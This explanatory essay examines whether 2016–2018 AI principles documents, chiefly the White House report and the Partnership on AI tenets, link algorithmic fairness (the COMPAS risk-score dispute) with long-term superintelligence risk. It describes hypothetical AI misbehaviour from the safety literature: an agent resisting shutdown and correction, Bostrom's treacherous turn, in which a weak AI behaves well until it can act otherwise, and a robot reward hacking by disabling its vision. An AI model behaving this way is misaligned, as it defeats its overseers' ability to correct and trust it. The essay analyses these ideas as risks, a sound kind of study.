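# AI principles and reports of 2016–2018 that covered both deployed algorithms and future intelligent agents

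## The two concerns in 2016, and how to tell integration from a list

Between 2016 and 2018, governments, companies, universities and professional bodies published dozens of statements on how people should build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Most were principles documents, which set out good practice but normally have no legal force. Six texts from those years covered two concerns that had mostly developed in separate circles: a White House report, the tenets of an industry body called the Partnership on AI, *Ethically Aligned Design* from the engineers' association IEEE, the Asilomar Principles, the Montreal Declaration, and draft guidelines from a European expert group.

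The fairness concerns were about deployed algorithms, the software that courts, employers and websites already used to score defendants, filter job applicants or label photographs. Critics feared bias, discrimination, opacity and a lack of accountability. The long-term concerns were about future intelligent agents, which nobody had built when the documents appeared and which would pursue goals with wide competence and little supervision. These concerns included whether people could control such agents, what goals the agents would have, and what effects might follow, up to human extinction. The AI in use in 2016 was narrow AI, built for one kind of task such as translation, whereas the long-term concerns were about general AI (AGI), at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field.

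A text integrates the two concerns when a reason, method or recommendation it gives for one also bears on the other. A text that covers both without any such connection only lists them.

### A risk score in Broward County

The best-known fairness case of the period involved COMPAS, a score American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would offend again. The company Northpointe derived it from 137 questions that defendants answered or that staff filled in from criminal records. Race was not one of the questions. In May 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* described the case of Paul Zilly, a Wisconsin man who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. His lawyer had accepted a deal for a year in county jail, but the judge saw a high score for future violence, threw out the deal and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal, the judge cut the term to 18 months, the sentence he thought he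 would have given without COMPAS. Northpointe treated its exact calculations as proprietary, so defendants could not check them.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the statistical work. The reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 scored before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated 5 and above as "higher risk". They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, which left 7,214 people with a long enough record to compare errors.

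| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those with no new arrest, share the score had marked higher risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Of those with a new arrest, share the score had marked low risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Of those marked higher risk, share with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

The figures in the first two rows made the news. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled higher risk, and white defendants who reoffended were far more likely than black ones to have been labeled low risk. In a regression that controlled for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and gender, black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to receive a higher score.

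Northpointe replied by letter that it did not accept ProPublica's results or the claims based on them. Later in 2016 it published a longer defence, *COMPAS Risk Scales: Demonstrating Accuracy Equity and Predictive Parity*. *Risk Assessments*, a set of law readings on Open Casebook, places this defence beside ProPublica's rejoinder. Predictive parity, the property in the table's last row, means that a higher-risk label should indicate about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, which was roughly true of COMPAS in ProPublica's own figures.

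Both sides could be right about the numbers. Let *p* be the share of a group with a new arrest, PPV the share with a new arrest among people marked higher risk, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom the score marked low. The false positive rate, the first row of the table, then follows:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR)$$

In ProPublica's data, *p* was about 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. When *p* differs between groups, an imperfect score with equal PPV and equal FNR must have unequal false positive rates. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and a co-author proved a general result of this kind the same year in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. The dispute was therefore about which kind of equality courts should give defendants, which more data could not settle.

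The data also had a flaw. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found a processing mistake that left too many reoffenders in the two-year files. The mistake inflates *p* and distorts the last row of the table. It should have little effect on the first two rows, because each is calculated only among reoffenders or only among non-reoffenders. A harder problem is that an arrest is an imperfect stand-in for a crime. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the records overstate how often that group reoffends, and that error carries over to any score checked against them.

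### An agent with a badly stated goal

The long-term concerns reached a wide public through *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book and summarised its argument in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. Bostrom thought there was a fairly sizeable chance that human-level machine intelligence would arrive by mid-century, and that superintelligence might follow soon after. He modelled the speed of this transition as effort divided by the difficulty of further improvement. Effort would jump once a system could do AI research itself, and one project might then get far enough ahead of the rest to achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever they were.

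John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), divided Bostrom's case into three theses. One is the first-mover advantage. The other two, which give reasons to expect bad goals, come from Bostrom's earlier paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very capable system could care only about making paperclips. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so he did not need to deny that a fully rational being would see moral truths. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same intermediate things. An agent is more likely to achieve its original goal if it is still running, still has that goal and controls more resources. It therefore has a reason to resist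 shutdown and correction even if nobody gave it any wish to survive.

Together, these make a small mistake in stating a goal dangerous. In the book excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom imagined an AI whose final goal is to "make the project's sponsor happy". While the AI is weak, it can do this only by being helpful, and everyone is pleased with it. Once it is capable enough, it finds that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain works better. Bostrom called this a treacherous turn. An observer would see good behaviour in testing from both a safe system and an unsafe one that is still weak. By contrast, anyone with the court records could count COMPAS's errors.

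Brundage collected three objections. The economist Robin Hanson held that innovation is spread across many places and separate skills, so no single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology speeds its progress, which weakens the claim that more effort would lead to an intelligence explosion. Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher, suspected that growing complexity might limit both machines and humans. Brundage agreed that Bostrom's book hardly settles the matter, and claimed only that it had refuted the view that such risks need no attention today. All three objections concern how fast an AI could improve and whether one project could take over. None addresses the problem of the sponsor stating a goal badly, which is the part of Bostrom's argument most obviously relevant to weaker systems.

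### Who worked on each, and where they met

Journalists, statisticians, criminologists and lawyers did much of the work on fairness in risk scores. Eric Holder, then US Attorney General, had warned in 2014 that such scores might bring bias into the courts. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil discussed ProPublica's findings the day after they appeared, in her mathbabe blog post *ProPublica report* (2016), and was about to publish a book on such models, *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Work on the long-term concerns was concentrated in a few small institutes: Bostrom's at Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked, and the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit focused on threats to human survival.

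The Future of Life Institute brought the long-term group together with mainstream AI researchers through a conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015 and an open letter that followed. The entrepreneur Elon Musk attended the conference and then gave $10 million for research grants, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The signatories listed in the institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) include Bostrom and Yudkowsky, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and the then president of the main American AI society. Bengio also signed. He could do so despite his doubts about an intelligence explosion, because the letter asked only for research to make AI systems "do what we want them to do". Neither O'Neil nor ProPublica's reporters are among the prominent names, though the letter came out more than a year before *Machine Bias*.

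Attached to the letter was a research agenda, and it is the nearest thing the six documents have to a forerunner. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, give the final text; a draft was in circulation by January 2015. Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, Daniel Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute, and Max Tegmark, a physicist, was president of the Future of Life Institute. They divided the agenda into short-term and long-term halves, labels that academics later disputed, and used the same four headings in both:

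- verification: proving that a system meets its formal requirements;
- validity: making sure that a system which meets them does nothing unwanted;
- security: keeping out people who would manipulate it;
- control: letting humans correct it once it is running.

Under validity, the short-term half gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible, which endlessly dumps its dirt and cleans it up again. The long-term half treats the same fault as part of the larger problem of value alignment, making an AI system's goals and behaviour agree with human values. The authors suggest that a system might infer those values by watching what people do. Under control, the short-term half covers the handover between a self-driving car and its driver, and the long-term half covers agents that do not resist being switched off. In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*,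 by another group, addressed several of these problems in ordinary machine learning.

The agenda, though, joins the engineering of reliable machines today with the engineering of safe agents later. It barely covers fairness. Russell and colleagues mention race, class and gender once, in a line on who might lose from automation. The sections on economics and law have no counterpart in the long-term half. A reader thinking of Zilly's case would find privacy, liability and weapons, but nothing about a score that errs more often against one group.

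### Four tests

Four questions about a text show whether its writers integrated the two concerns.

One test of integration is whether a document gives a single argument for acting on both concerns. "AI should benefit humanity" is too broad to count, because it would support any item on any list. The argument that a system's goal can differ from the result people want is specific enough. It explains the vacuum cleaner and electrode examples, and part of the problem with COMPAS, which its makers checked against arrests while courts cared about crimes.

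Cross-references are easier to spot. A passage on one concern must rely on a passage about the other, so putting both topics under one heading is not enough. For example, Russell and colleagues discuss guarantees for machine learning in their short-term half, then return to them in the long-term half to explain what very capable systems would add.

A common action is a single measure that would reduce both kinds of harm and has somebody to carry it out. Research on verification is a fair candidate. An audit of past results, like ProPublica's, is a weaker candidate because Bostrom's treacherous turn describes an agent whose past results look fine.

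The hardest requirement is a rule for which concern gives way when there isn't enough money, staff or political attention for both. Russell and colleagues came closest with a comparison to home insurance, where a risk need only be non-negligible to justify a modest outlay. That is an argument for spending something on the long term, but it doesn't help a funder who must choose between two good proposals.

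The sentence pairs below are invented. Each pair in the middle column passes the test, and the pair next to it covers similar topics but only lists them.

| Test | As integration | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| Common reason | "A hiring filter and a future agent can both reach the goal we wrote down and miss the one we meant. Developers must therefore check stated goals against real effects in both." | "Hiring filters must not discriminate. Advanced AI must stay under human control." |
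| Cross-references | "Section 2 requires lenders to log every automated decision. Section 7 extends that log to autonomous agents, because nobody can correct an agent without knowing what it did." | "Section 2 requires lenders to log every automated decision. Section 7 calls for study of the risks of autonomous agents." |
| Common action | "An outside auditor will examine each system before release. The auditor will look for unequal error rates and for ways the system gets round its limits." | "The equality office will audit benefit algorithms. The research council will fund work on superintelligence." |
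| Rule for competing claims | "When funds run short, agencies will deal first with harm that people already suffer. They will still reserve a tenth of the budget for harm that nobody could later undo." | "Unfair algorithms demand urgent action. Preventing catastrophe is also of the highest importance." |

A text can pass one test and fail the other three. Passing does not prove good judgement, since a rule that always put one concern last would pass the fourth test.

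The six documents differ a good deal in form, and a page of tenets has less room for cross-references than a government report. The earliest, Suleyman's *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016), introduced the Partnership on 28 September 2016 as a joint project of DeepMind, Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. The Partnership's commitments are in its *Tenets*. The second, the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (National Science and Technology Council, 2016), followed on 12 October.

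| Document | Author body | Date | Length | Legal force | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House report | National Science and Technology Council | 12 October 2016 | 48 pages | None; recommendations | Federal agencies and others who shape AI |
| Tenets | Partnership on AI | 28 September 2016 | 8 tenets, about 300 words | None; members "endeavor to uphold" them | Member companies and the public |
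| *Ethically Aligned Design* | IEEE's initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems | December 2016; later versions in 2017 and 2019 | Over 100 pages in the first version | None | Engineers and designers, also policymakers |
| Asilomar Principles | Future of Life Institute, with conference participants | January 2017 | 23 principles | None; people sign voluntarily | AI researchers, funders and policymakers |
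| Montreal Declaration | Université de Montréal, after public consultation | Begun November 2017; final text December 2018 | 10 principles | None; people and organisations sign voluntarily | Citizens, organisations and political representatives |
| Draft guidelines for trustworthy AI | High-Level Expert Group appointed by the European Commission | December 2018; final text April 2019 | Just under 40 pages in draft | None; voluntary | Those who develop, deploy or use AI |

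## The White House report of October 2016

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI in May 2016. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, and Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology co-chaired it. Terah Lyons, who later moved to the Partnership on AI, was its executive secretary. Members came from bodies as varied as the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Department of Education.

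The White House science office sought outside opinion through five public workshops, held with universities and other partners, and a public request for comments. More than 2,000 people attended the workshops, and the request drew 161 responses. The organisers divided the workshops by theme, and the report's chapter on fairness and safety kept that division.

| Workshop | Date and place | Where the chapter draws on it |
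|---|---|---|
| AI, Law, and Governance | 24 May, Seattle | Fairness passage |
| AI for Social Good | 7 June, Washington | Fairness passage |
| Future of AI | 23 June, Palo Alto | Nowhere by name |
| AI Technology, Safety, and Control | 28 June, Pittsburgh | Safety passage, and one argument in the fairness passage |
| Social and Economic Impacts of AI | 7 July, New York | Fairness passage |

Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told the safety workshop that AI algorithms were too opaque for anyone to rule out bad outcomes by inspection. He said the most effective protection was to make a long list of possible bad outcomes and write specialised tests for them. The subcommittee used this safety advice in its discussion of bias.

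Conn (2016), introducing an interview for the Future of Life Institute in *Transcript*, complained that speakers at the workshops kept insisting that the talks should cover only short-term AI. She said they then described their own research, which involved control, transparency and bias, issues that more advanced systems would raise too. The topics do overlap, although the same issue may need different solutions in current and more advanced systems.

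The written responses were more divided. *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reprints extracts from them. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". Manuel Beltran of Boeing expected "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" from AGI. Stephen Smith, writing for the main American AI society, reported that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence, but he called research on safer methods urgent. He also suggested that in some settings the government might limit the speed and scale of automated decisions so that people could still oversee them. The subcommittee's views were close to Smith's on superintelligence and safety engineering, but not on limiting automated decisions.

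### Where the two concerns appear

The subcommittee discusses superintelligence in the introduction, as part of a survey of the state of AI. In a few paragraphs, it describes an intelligence explosion of the kind that Bostrom feared, and adds in a footnote that such explosive growth is far from certain. It then judges what this means for policy and goes on to explain machine learning. A chapter 22 pages later covers both fairness and safety.

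The report makes its main connecting claim near the start of that chapter: "At a technical level, the challenges of fairness and safety are related." The subcommittee argued that people working on either problem try to avoid unintended consequences and need evidence that would justify other people's confidence in the system. This argument is specific enough to count as a common reason for covering both problems, because it implies that a method for one should work on the other. The chapter names several such methods, including black-box testing, in which a tester gives a system invented cases and observes what it does. The same procedure works for comparing two fictional loan applicants who differ only in their postcode or two simulated streets that differ only in their lighting.

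In this claim, the subcommittee was referring to the safety of near-term machines, such as cars, robots and other equipment that must leave the "closed world" of the laboratory for an "open world" where unpredictable things happen. The opening of the next chapter lists "the long-term challenges of AI" separately from "the specific issues relating to fairness and safety".

### Real names, false names and photo captions

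The fairness passage cites ProPublica's work on COMPAS. The subcommittee also used a hypothetical case from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt to correct the belief that an algorithm will be biased only if its developers are. In Hardt's example, a website requires real names and uses machine learning to find false ones. People who invent names often choose fanciful ones, so the model learns that a first name no other user has is probably false. This rule works well for the population overall, but it wrongly flags real names from a small ethnic group with its own distinct first names.

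The report gives no figures for this, but invented ones show how it happens. Suppose the site has 100,000 accounts. Of these, 10,000 have false names, and 8,000 of the false names are unique. The other 90,000 people use their real names: 89,000 belong to the majority and 1,000 to the minority. Each group has 1,000 first names, all equally common. In a group of *n* people, the probability that a given person shares a first name with nobody is

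$$P(\text{unique}) = \left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\right)^{n-1}$$

For the minority this comes to 0.368. For the majority it is practically zero.

| | Accounts | Flagged as false |
|---|---|---|
| False names | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Real names, majority | 89,000 | about 0 |
| Real names, minority | 1,000 | about 368 |

The company would be pleased with this model. It classifies 97.6 percent of accounts correctly, and about 96 percent of the names it flags really are false. But every real person it flags belongs to the minority, and it flags more than a third of them, who may then lose their accounts. Nobody gave the minority's names special treatment, and the data include the minority in its true proportion. The group is simply small. With ten times as many accounts in the same proportions, the typical minority name would have about ten bearers and the problem would almost disappear. (Real first names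 differ a lot in how common they are, so an actual site would wrongly flag some of the majority as well.)

A single accuracy figure would hide all this. The company would have to count errors separately for each group, as ProPublica did in Broward County.

The other example was a real failure, in which a model for captioning photographs labelled some close-up pictures of dark-skinned people "gorilla". The model had done well in tests on photographs in general, but it had no concept of race or of the history that made this mistake so much worse than others. The subcommittee recommended testing the labelling of human faces in particular, and having people who would recognise an unacceptable label review some of the results.

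Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who had recently moved from Google to the research company OpenAI, explained the same error differently in the interview that Conn introduced. Much of the model's training data had shown white people, he said, so these pictures were unlike those it had learned from. The model should have detected the difference and lowered its confidence. Researchers call this problem distributional shift and usually discuss it as a matter of safety. On Amodei's account, one fault in a narrow AI was both a safety failure and an insult to the people in the photographs. His remedy would not help with Hardt's website, where the unfairness is not a failure of robustness, because the model receives the same kind of data it learned from.

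### Five problems with a cleaning robot

Amodei had also spoken at the Pittsburgh workshop, and the safety passage quotes at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which he had co-written that June. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. It sorts accidents by where in the design process the fault arises and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

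| Problem | Source of the fault | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The stated goal leaves out things that matter | Knock over a vase because that is quicker |
| Reward hacking | A trick satisfies the stated goal | Switch off its vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking against the real goal costs too much to do often | Throw away a stray phone as if it were a sweet wrapper |
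| Safe exploration | The system learns by trying things | Push a wet mop into an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | Use methods from one workplace that are dangerous in another |

More careful instructions would not solve these problems. To prevent side effects, a designer can penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but cannot list everything else it might damage. Amodei and his co-authors considered penalising any change from the room's starting state, but a robot penalised this way would also try to stop people from changing the room. A better version compares the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, although "nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. Another idea is to penalise the robot's influence, which is roughly the range of outcomes it can choose between. But this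 measure would count a button that cuts the power to a million homes as only one bit of influence, because the robot has just two options, to press it or not.

They kept their distance from superintelligence. Scenarios of that kind could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", they wrote. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, announced the paper in similar terms. Even so, they expected their approach to be useful against both short-term and long-term risks. Amodei said in the interview that if an AI more powerful than humans had these same problems, the result would be something like Bostrom's scenarios. Bostrom's institute took a similar view in its response to the White House, one of those that MIRI reprinted. It proposed four research topics for long-term concerns, and two of them, reward hacking and scalable oversight, are also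 in the table above. (The others were systems that do not resist interruption and systems that infer what their users want.)

The report presents the five problems as practical ones in making a robot effective and safe, and sums them up as a question of giving machines common sense. It does not link them to fairness or superintelligence, although the subcommittee had material to connect the two. By early September, Amodei had publicly traced a racist caption to one of the five problems, and Bostrom's institute had publicly put two others on its long-term agenda.

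The five problems also had limits as a link between deployed algorithms and future agents. Amodei and colleagues listed fairness separately, among related topics where they hoped for a "fruitful intersection" with their own. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five definitions with real cases and looked for aspects that existing frameworks do not adequately address. Paul Zilly's case in Wisconsin suggests some of these aspects. A more accurate score might have helped him, but so might a judge who gave the score less weight or a company that let the defence check its calculations, and neither of those changes concerns the design of a learning system.

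Testing, which was meant to serve both fairness and safety, may not work for superintelligence. Andrew Critch of MIRI argued in his response to the White House that building a system to see what happens is useful at present, but is the wrong way to develop a superintelligent machine. He wanted researchers to look for ways around their own safeguards, as computer security staff do, and to start on a theory that would let them reason about such a machine before running it, even in tests. Amodei preferred problems he could test straight away, because repeated experiments correct a researcher's mistakes. Which of them was right depends on whether the behaviour of weaker systems is a good guide to that of stronger ones, which it would not be in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

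### "Almost exactly the same" policies

The subcommittee connected present risks with superintelligence through an argument about policy. It concluded that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy" because the government should adopt "almost exactly the same" policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified.

It is easiest to examine this one measure at a time. Let *c* be what a measure costs, $b_0$ its benefit if the fears are unfounded, $b_1$ its benefit if they are justified, and *p* the probability that they are justified. The measure is worth adopting when

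$$(1-p)\,b_0 + p\,b_1 > c$$

If both benefits exceed the cost, the government should act whatever it thinks of superintelligence, and if neither does, it should not act. The value of *p* matters only for a measure where one benefit exceeds the cost and the other does not. The subcommittee was assuming that hardly any such measures existed.

The report's approach depended on four conditions. General AI had to be far enough away that it needed no special preparation yet. Officials also had to be able to notice its approach. President Obama assumed they could in a *Wired* interview that MIRI quoted, where he said that people who watched for benchmarks would "be able to see it coming and figure it out". Work on present risks had to build skills that would also help with later ones. Finally, there had to be no expensive precaution that needed to start early but that only long-term fears would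 justify.

In 2016 these were reasonable assumptions for most government actions. Better testing and stronger computer security are worth funding in either case. The subcommittee also wanted research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them, which costs little compared with the harm it might prevent.

The subcommittee gave security, privacy and safety as examples of present risks whose treatment would prepare the country for later ones. It left out fairness, though it offered the list only as examples. Auditing a risk score is certainly worthwhile whether or not anyone should fear superintelligence, but that shows only that the audit is compatible with long-term fears. To integrate present and long-term concerns, the audit would also have to help with the long-term ones.

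The subcommittee also set rough priorities in this passage. The government should address present risks, invest in some research on later ones, and not let superintelligence become "the main driver of public policy". The subcommittee named no sum or share for this research, so an official awarding grants would know to favor present risks but not by how much.

The argument works less well for a pause in training. Suppose a company stops training its most capable model for several weeks to improve its security and its control over the system, or waits two weeks before using each new model for research on AI capabilities.

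These pauses have no obvious counterpart in fairness. A biased risk score causes harm when a court uses it, so keeping it out of court is enough to prevent that harm. Delaying a system's training makes sense only if the system can become dangerous before anyone uses it, or if greater capability is itself part of the danger.

A pause after a breach of a company's controls would be weak evidence against the subcommittee's view, because a company might stop work after any such breach without considering superintelligence. The evidence would be stronger if no incident had prompted the pause. The two-week wait is the clearest case because it is a precaution about AI systems that speed up AI research, which is how the intelligence explosion in the report's introduction begins.

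An example with invented numbers shows why such measures divide people. Suppose a delay does 10 units of harm, and does 2 units of good if the fears are unfounded or 100 if they are justified. The delay is worthwhile if *p*, the chance that the fears are justified, is above about 8 percent. Someone who puts that chance at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 20 percent will disagree about the delay, even if they agree on every policy for present risks.

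The subcommittee has a reasonable defence, because it was writing about federal policy, not company policy, and only for the near to medium term. On this reading, the argument was sound when the subcommittee made it, but how long it would remain so depended on how soon General AI might arrive.

### What the report told people to do

The subcommittee made 23 recommendations. Eight of them bear on fairness, safety or the long-term development of AI.

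| No. | Recommendation | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The subcommittee should monitor AI and report to senior officials, especially on milestones | Mainly long-term |
| 11 | The government should monitor AI in other countries, especially milestones | Long-term, and national competition |
| 12 | Industry should tell the government about its progress and any milestones likely soon | Mainly long-term |
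| 13 | The government should give priority to basic and long-term research | Neither in particular |
| 16 | Federal agencies should make sure that systems used in important decisions about individuals are effective and fair | Fairness |
| 17 | Agencies that fund such systems in states and cities should require transparency and evidence of fairness | Fairness |
| 18 | Schools and universities should teach ethics, security, privacy and safety as part of AI courses | Fairness and near-term safety |
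| 19 | AI and safety professionals should build a mature field of AI safety engineering | Near-term safety |

Recommendation 13 uses "long-term", which is easy to misread, to describe research that takes many years to produce benefits. The subcommittee recommended such research because private firms invest too little in basic science, since everyone benefits from it but only the firm pays for it. This research might well make superintelligence arrive sooner.

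The milestones in recommendations 10 to 12 concern General AI. The subcommittee had asked researchers what would signal that it was getting close, and they gave three kinds of answer. Some would look for a single system that could handle broad, loosely defined tasks, such as a robot as good as a person at all routine housework. Others would look for one method that replaced several separate ones, or for progress on a specific technical problem. The usual example was transfer learning, in which a model that has learned to translate English into Spanish can quickly pick up Chinese and French, or write poetry in Russian.

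Recommendation 16 is the best example of an action that serves both fairness and near-term safety. Under it, agencies are to establish fairness through "evidence-based verification and validation". A few pages earlier, the subcommittee had used the same terms for what AI developers could learn from the makers of aircraft and power plants. Recommendations 10 to 12 have no comparable connection to the rest. An official who followed them would learn how close General AI was, but not whether a benefits agency was treating people fairly.

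### The research plan

The White House released a companion document, the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), to set priorities for federally funded research. The Computing Research Association (CRA 2016) noted that the plan attracted less press than the main report. The plan is bolder than the main report on long-term safety.

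The task force that wrote the plan put fairness in Strategy 3, on ethical, legal and societal implications, and safety in Strategy 4. Long-term safety belongs to Strategy 4 as well, in a paragraph headed "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". The paragraph begins with the possibility that AI systems may one day make substantial changes to their own software. It then asks for research on

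- architectures that check whether a system still behaves as its designers originally intended;
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it;
- methods by which a system can infer its users' values;
- value frameworks that a system provably cannot alter by modifying itself.

The main report's safety passage has nothing like this. The strategy opens with problems of current systems, including goals that do not match what the programmer intended, so a reader can follow the same problem from present machines to self-modifying ones.

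The link with fairness is weaker. Both strategies discuss transparency, Strategy 3 so that people can check decisions for bias and Strategy 4 so that, for instance, a doctor can justify a diagnosis. The strategies match more closely on monitoring, though the task force seems to have missed this. Strategy 3 describes a design in which a separate monitoring agent judges whether each action of the main system is ethical and legal. Strategy 4 calls for systems that monitor themselves for departures from their original goals. Research on either would probably help with the other, but the plan does not cross-reference them.

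The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The National Science and Technology Council's plan does not rank its strategies or divide such a sum among them. Its covering letter, dated 13 October, leaves individual agencies to set their own research agendas.

### A welcome and an objection

Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo complained that autumn that talk of future AI was drawing attention away from systems already in use. Some people who worked on the long-term concerns were also dissatisfied, but MIRI called the report "very promising" because the subcommittee had acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended research on longer-term capabilities. The passage MIRI quoted in support also contains the advice that superintelligence should have little impact on current policy. MIRI presumably considered a government recommendation to fund research enough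 progress, since some respondents had just dismissed its subject as science fiction.

Bill Hibbard, who had argued for democratic control of AI in a 2002 book, criticized the report in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016). The subcommittee had written that many people compared the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing. Hibbard thought the appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain were better comparisons. He suspected that the officials knew this and did not want to alarm the public.

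Hibbard complained that the underestimate had led to weak recommendations. The subcommittee wanted transparency from state and local systems that received federal money, while Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and means of all advanced AI systems. He also raised a concern about fairness in the far future. Once people can buy artificial intelligence in any size, he wrote, the wealthy will buy more intelligence and use it to gain more wealth. Natural humans would then be unable to follow the most important policy discussions.

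Hibbard's position is more integrated than the report's, since he would apply one disclosure rule to both a sentencing score and a superintelligent machine. It also counts against the claim about identical policies, because his belief in a much greater impact led him to a much stricter rule. He accepted that publishing how advanced AI works could help people who want to misuse it. In response, he proposed a government effort to detect and analyse powerful systems, like the efforts for nuclear and biological weapons, which would be a large undertaking. Disclosure might also reveal little because, as the subcommittee had explained, people can know every number in a trained model and still be unable to say why it decides as it does.

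### The forecast ten years later

Much of the report's reasoning depended on its forecast that General AI was at least decades away. The National Science and Technology Council endorsed this view, which it called a consensus among private-sector experts, and the covering letter described human-level machines as "very unlikely" in the next 20 years. The research plan was more cautious, stating that most researchers believed General AI was decades away but that there was "no general consensus".

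The main report contained two reasons to doubt the forecast that General AI was "very unlikely" by 2036. In a survey it cited, half the AI researchers who responded gave General AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040. It also cited a review of past technology forecasts, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than a coin toss.

By late 2026 the forecast looked far too confident. Commercial models now routinely showed two of the signs that researchers had described to the subcommittee: one method in place of many, and skills that transfer between fields. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, by solving five of that year's six problems.

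None of this shows whether AI can do housework, which General AI would also have to manage. Ten of the 20 years also remain. But the report had described a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI, and little progress over decades in crossing it. A government that read this in 2016 had good reason to think it could put off any policy justified only by long-term fears, but it had less time than the report led it to expect.

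## The Partnership on AI tenets of September 2016

Two weeks before the White House report, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership on AI, a non-profit to work out good practice for their own industry. Conn (2016), in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*, reported that its first co-chairs were Mustafa Suleyman of Google's DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The founders had some ties to the people who worked on the long-term concerns. Francesca Rossi, who represented IBM, sat on the Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board with Bostrom, who welcomed the Partnership as a forum for discussing responsible innovation.

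The founders aimed to formulate best practices, improve public understanding of AI and provide an open platform for discussion. *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* (Parloff, 2016) quoted their announcement that the Partnership "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies", though the companies could still lobby on their own. Horvitz said in Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* that the Partnership's research might also help regulators see where rules were appropriate. Parloff suspected that the companies partly wanted to calm public fears. He considered fears about jobs rational, but fears of runaway machine intelligence irrational or at least premature.

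### What the members promised

The Partnership on AI tenets begin with a commitment to "benefit and empower as many people as possible", a phrase that the Asilomar Principles reused. In tenets 2 to 5, members promise to educate and listen to the public, support open research on the effects of AI, make AI research accountable to a broad range of people, and involve the business community. Tenet 7 is about making AI systems understandable, and tenet 8 is about cooperation among AI scientists and engineers.

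Tenet 6 is the longest and the closest to a list of risks. Each of its five parts is broad enough to suit both critics of risk scores and people worried about future agents. None of the illustrative examples in this table comes from the founders.

| Part of tenet 6 | Applied to a court's risk score | Applied to a future agent |
|---|---|---|
| Protect people's privacy and security | Keep defendants' answers confidential | Stop the agent from spying on people |
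| Understand and respect the interests of everyone AI may affect | Compare errors for black and white defendants | Consider people who never chose to use the agent |
| Keep researchers socially responsible and engaged with AI's influence on society | Follow how judges use the score | Think about where the research is leading |
| Ensure that AI is "robust, reliable, trustworthy", and works within secure constraints | Check the score again before using it in a new county | Keep the agent within the limits its designers set |
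| Oppose AI that would violate human rights or international conventions, and promote safeguards that do no harm | Keep the score out of hearings where it would make a trial unfair | Refuse to build an agent that nobody can control |

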